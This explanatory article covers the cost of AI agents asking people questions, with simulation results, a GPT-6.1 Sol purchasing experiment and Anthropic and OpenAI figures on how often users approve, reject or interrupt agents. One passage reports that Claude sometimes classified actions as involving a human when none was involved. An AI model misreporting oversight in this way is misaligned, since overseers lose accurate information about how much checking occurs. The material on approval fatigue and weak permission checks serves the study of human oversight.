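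In 864 computer-generated cases with three or four agents, the policy's average cost was 0.07% above the optimum, and the largest gap was 1.87%. Its cost was lower than that of three simple rules: 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% lower than searching once before asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order.

Most of that saving comes without coordination. A policy that weighed searching against asking for each agent separately did only about 1% worse than the pairwise policy. The benefit of coordination grew with the number of agents, from 2% with four to 12% with 48. Someone who runs two agents probably needs only a sensible rule for each.

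The researchers also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four, with a script in place of the person. Coordination saved 11% when the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, and at most 2.5% in the other conditions. The 11% is an average over only ten groups, and the saving varied widely between them, but the average is close to the 9.4% their model predicts.

In the model, every answer from the person is correct and every question takes the same effort. The model therefore accounts for the delay a question causes other agents, but not for the person's fatigue. If people answer less reliably as questions accumulate, each question harms the other agents more than the policy assumes. The model also lets a person answer only one question per period, whereas people often answer several in one sitting, which saves some of the effort of noticing each question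 and returning to other work.

The model applies more directly to clarifications than to corrections, because an agent that has made a mistake usually hasn't detected it.

### How often people approve, reject and interrupt

Anthropic's February study of agent use measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. After so short a wait, a person may not have started anything else, so recalling the task and returning to other work takes little effort. But the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. After a wait that long, a person has probably moved on to other work, so answering a question takes more effort.

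Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Across the wider range of agents that developers had built on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude made these classifications and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

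People approve small requests more often than large ones. According to Anthropic's August figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. The high approval rate for actions doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the actions are harmless and plans give people more to disagree with. Still, the testers failed to refuse a dangerous command, which suggests that many approvals involve little checking. OpenAI also reports that Codex users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, partly because of fatigue.

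Small requests are more expensive than they look when the person rarely rejects one. In a hypothetical case, a developer sees 100 permission prompts in a day, spends ten seconds on each and rejects three. That takes almost 17 minutes, which at $60 an hour is about $5.60 per rejection. If returning to other work takes another 20 seconds after each prompt, the cost rises to about $17 per rejection.
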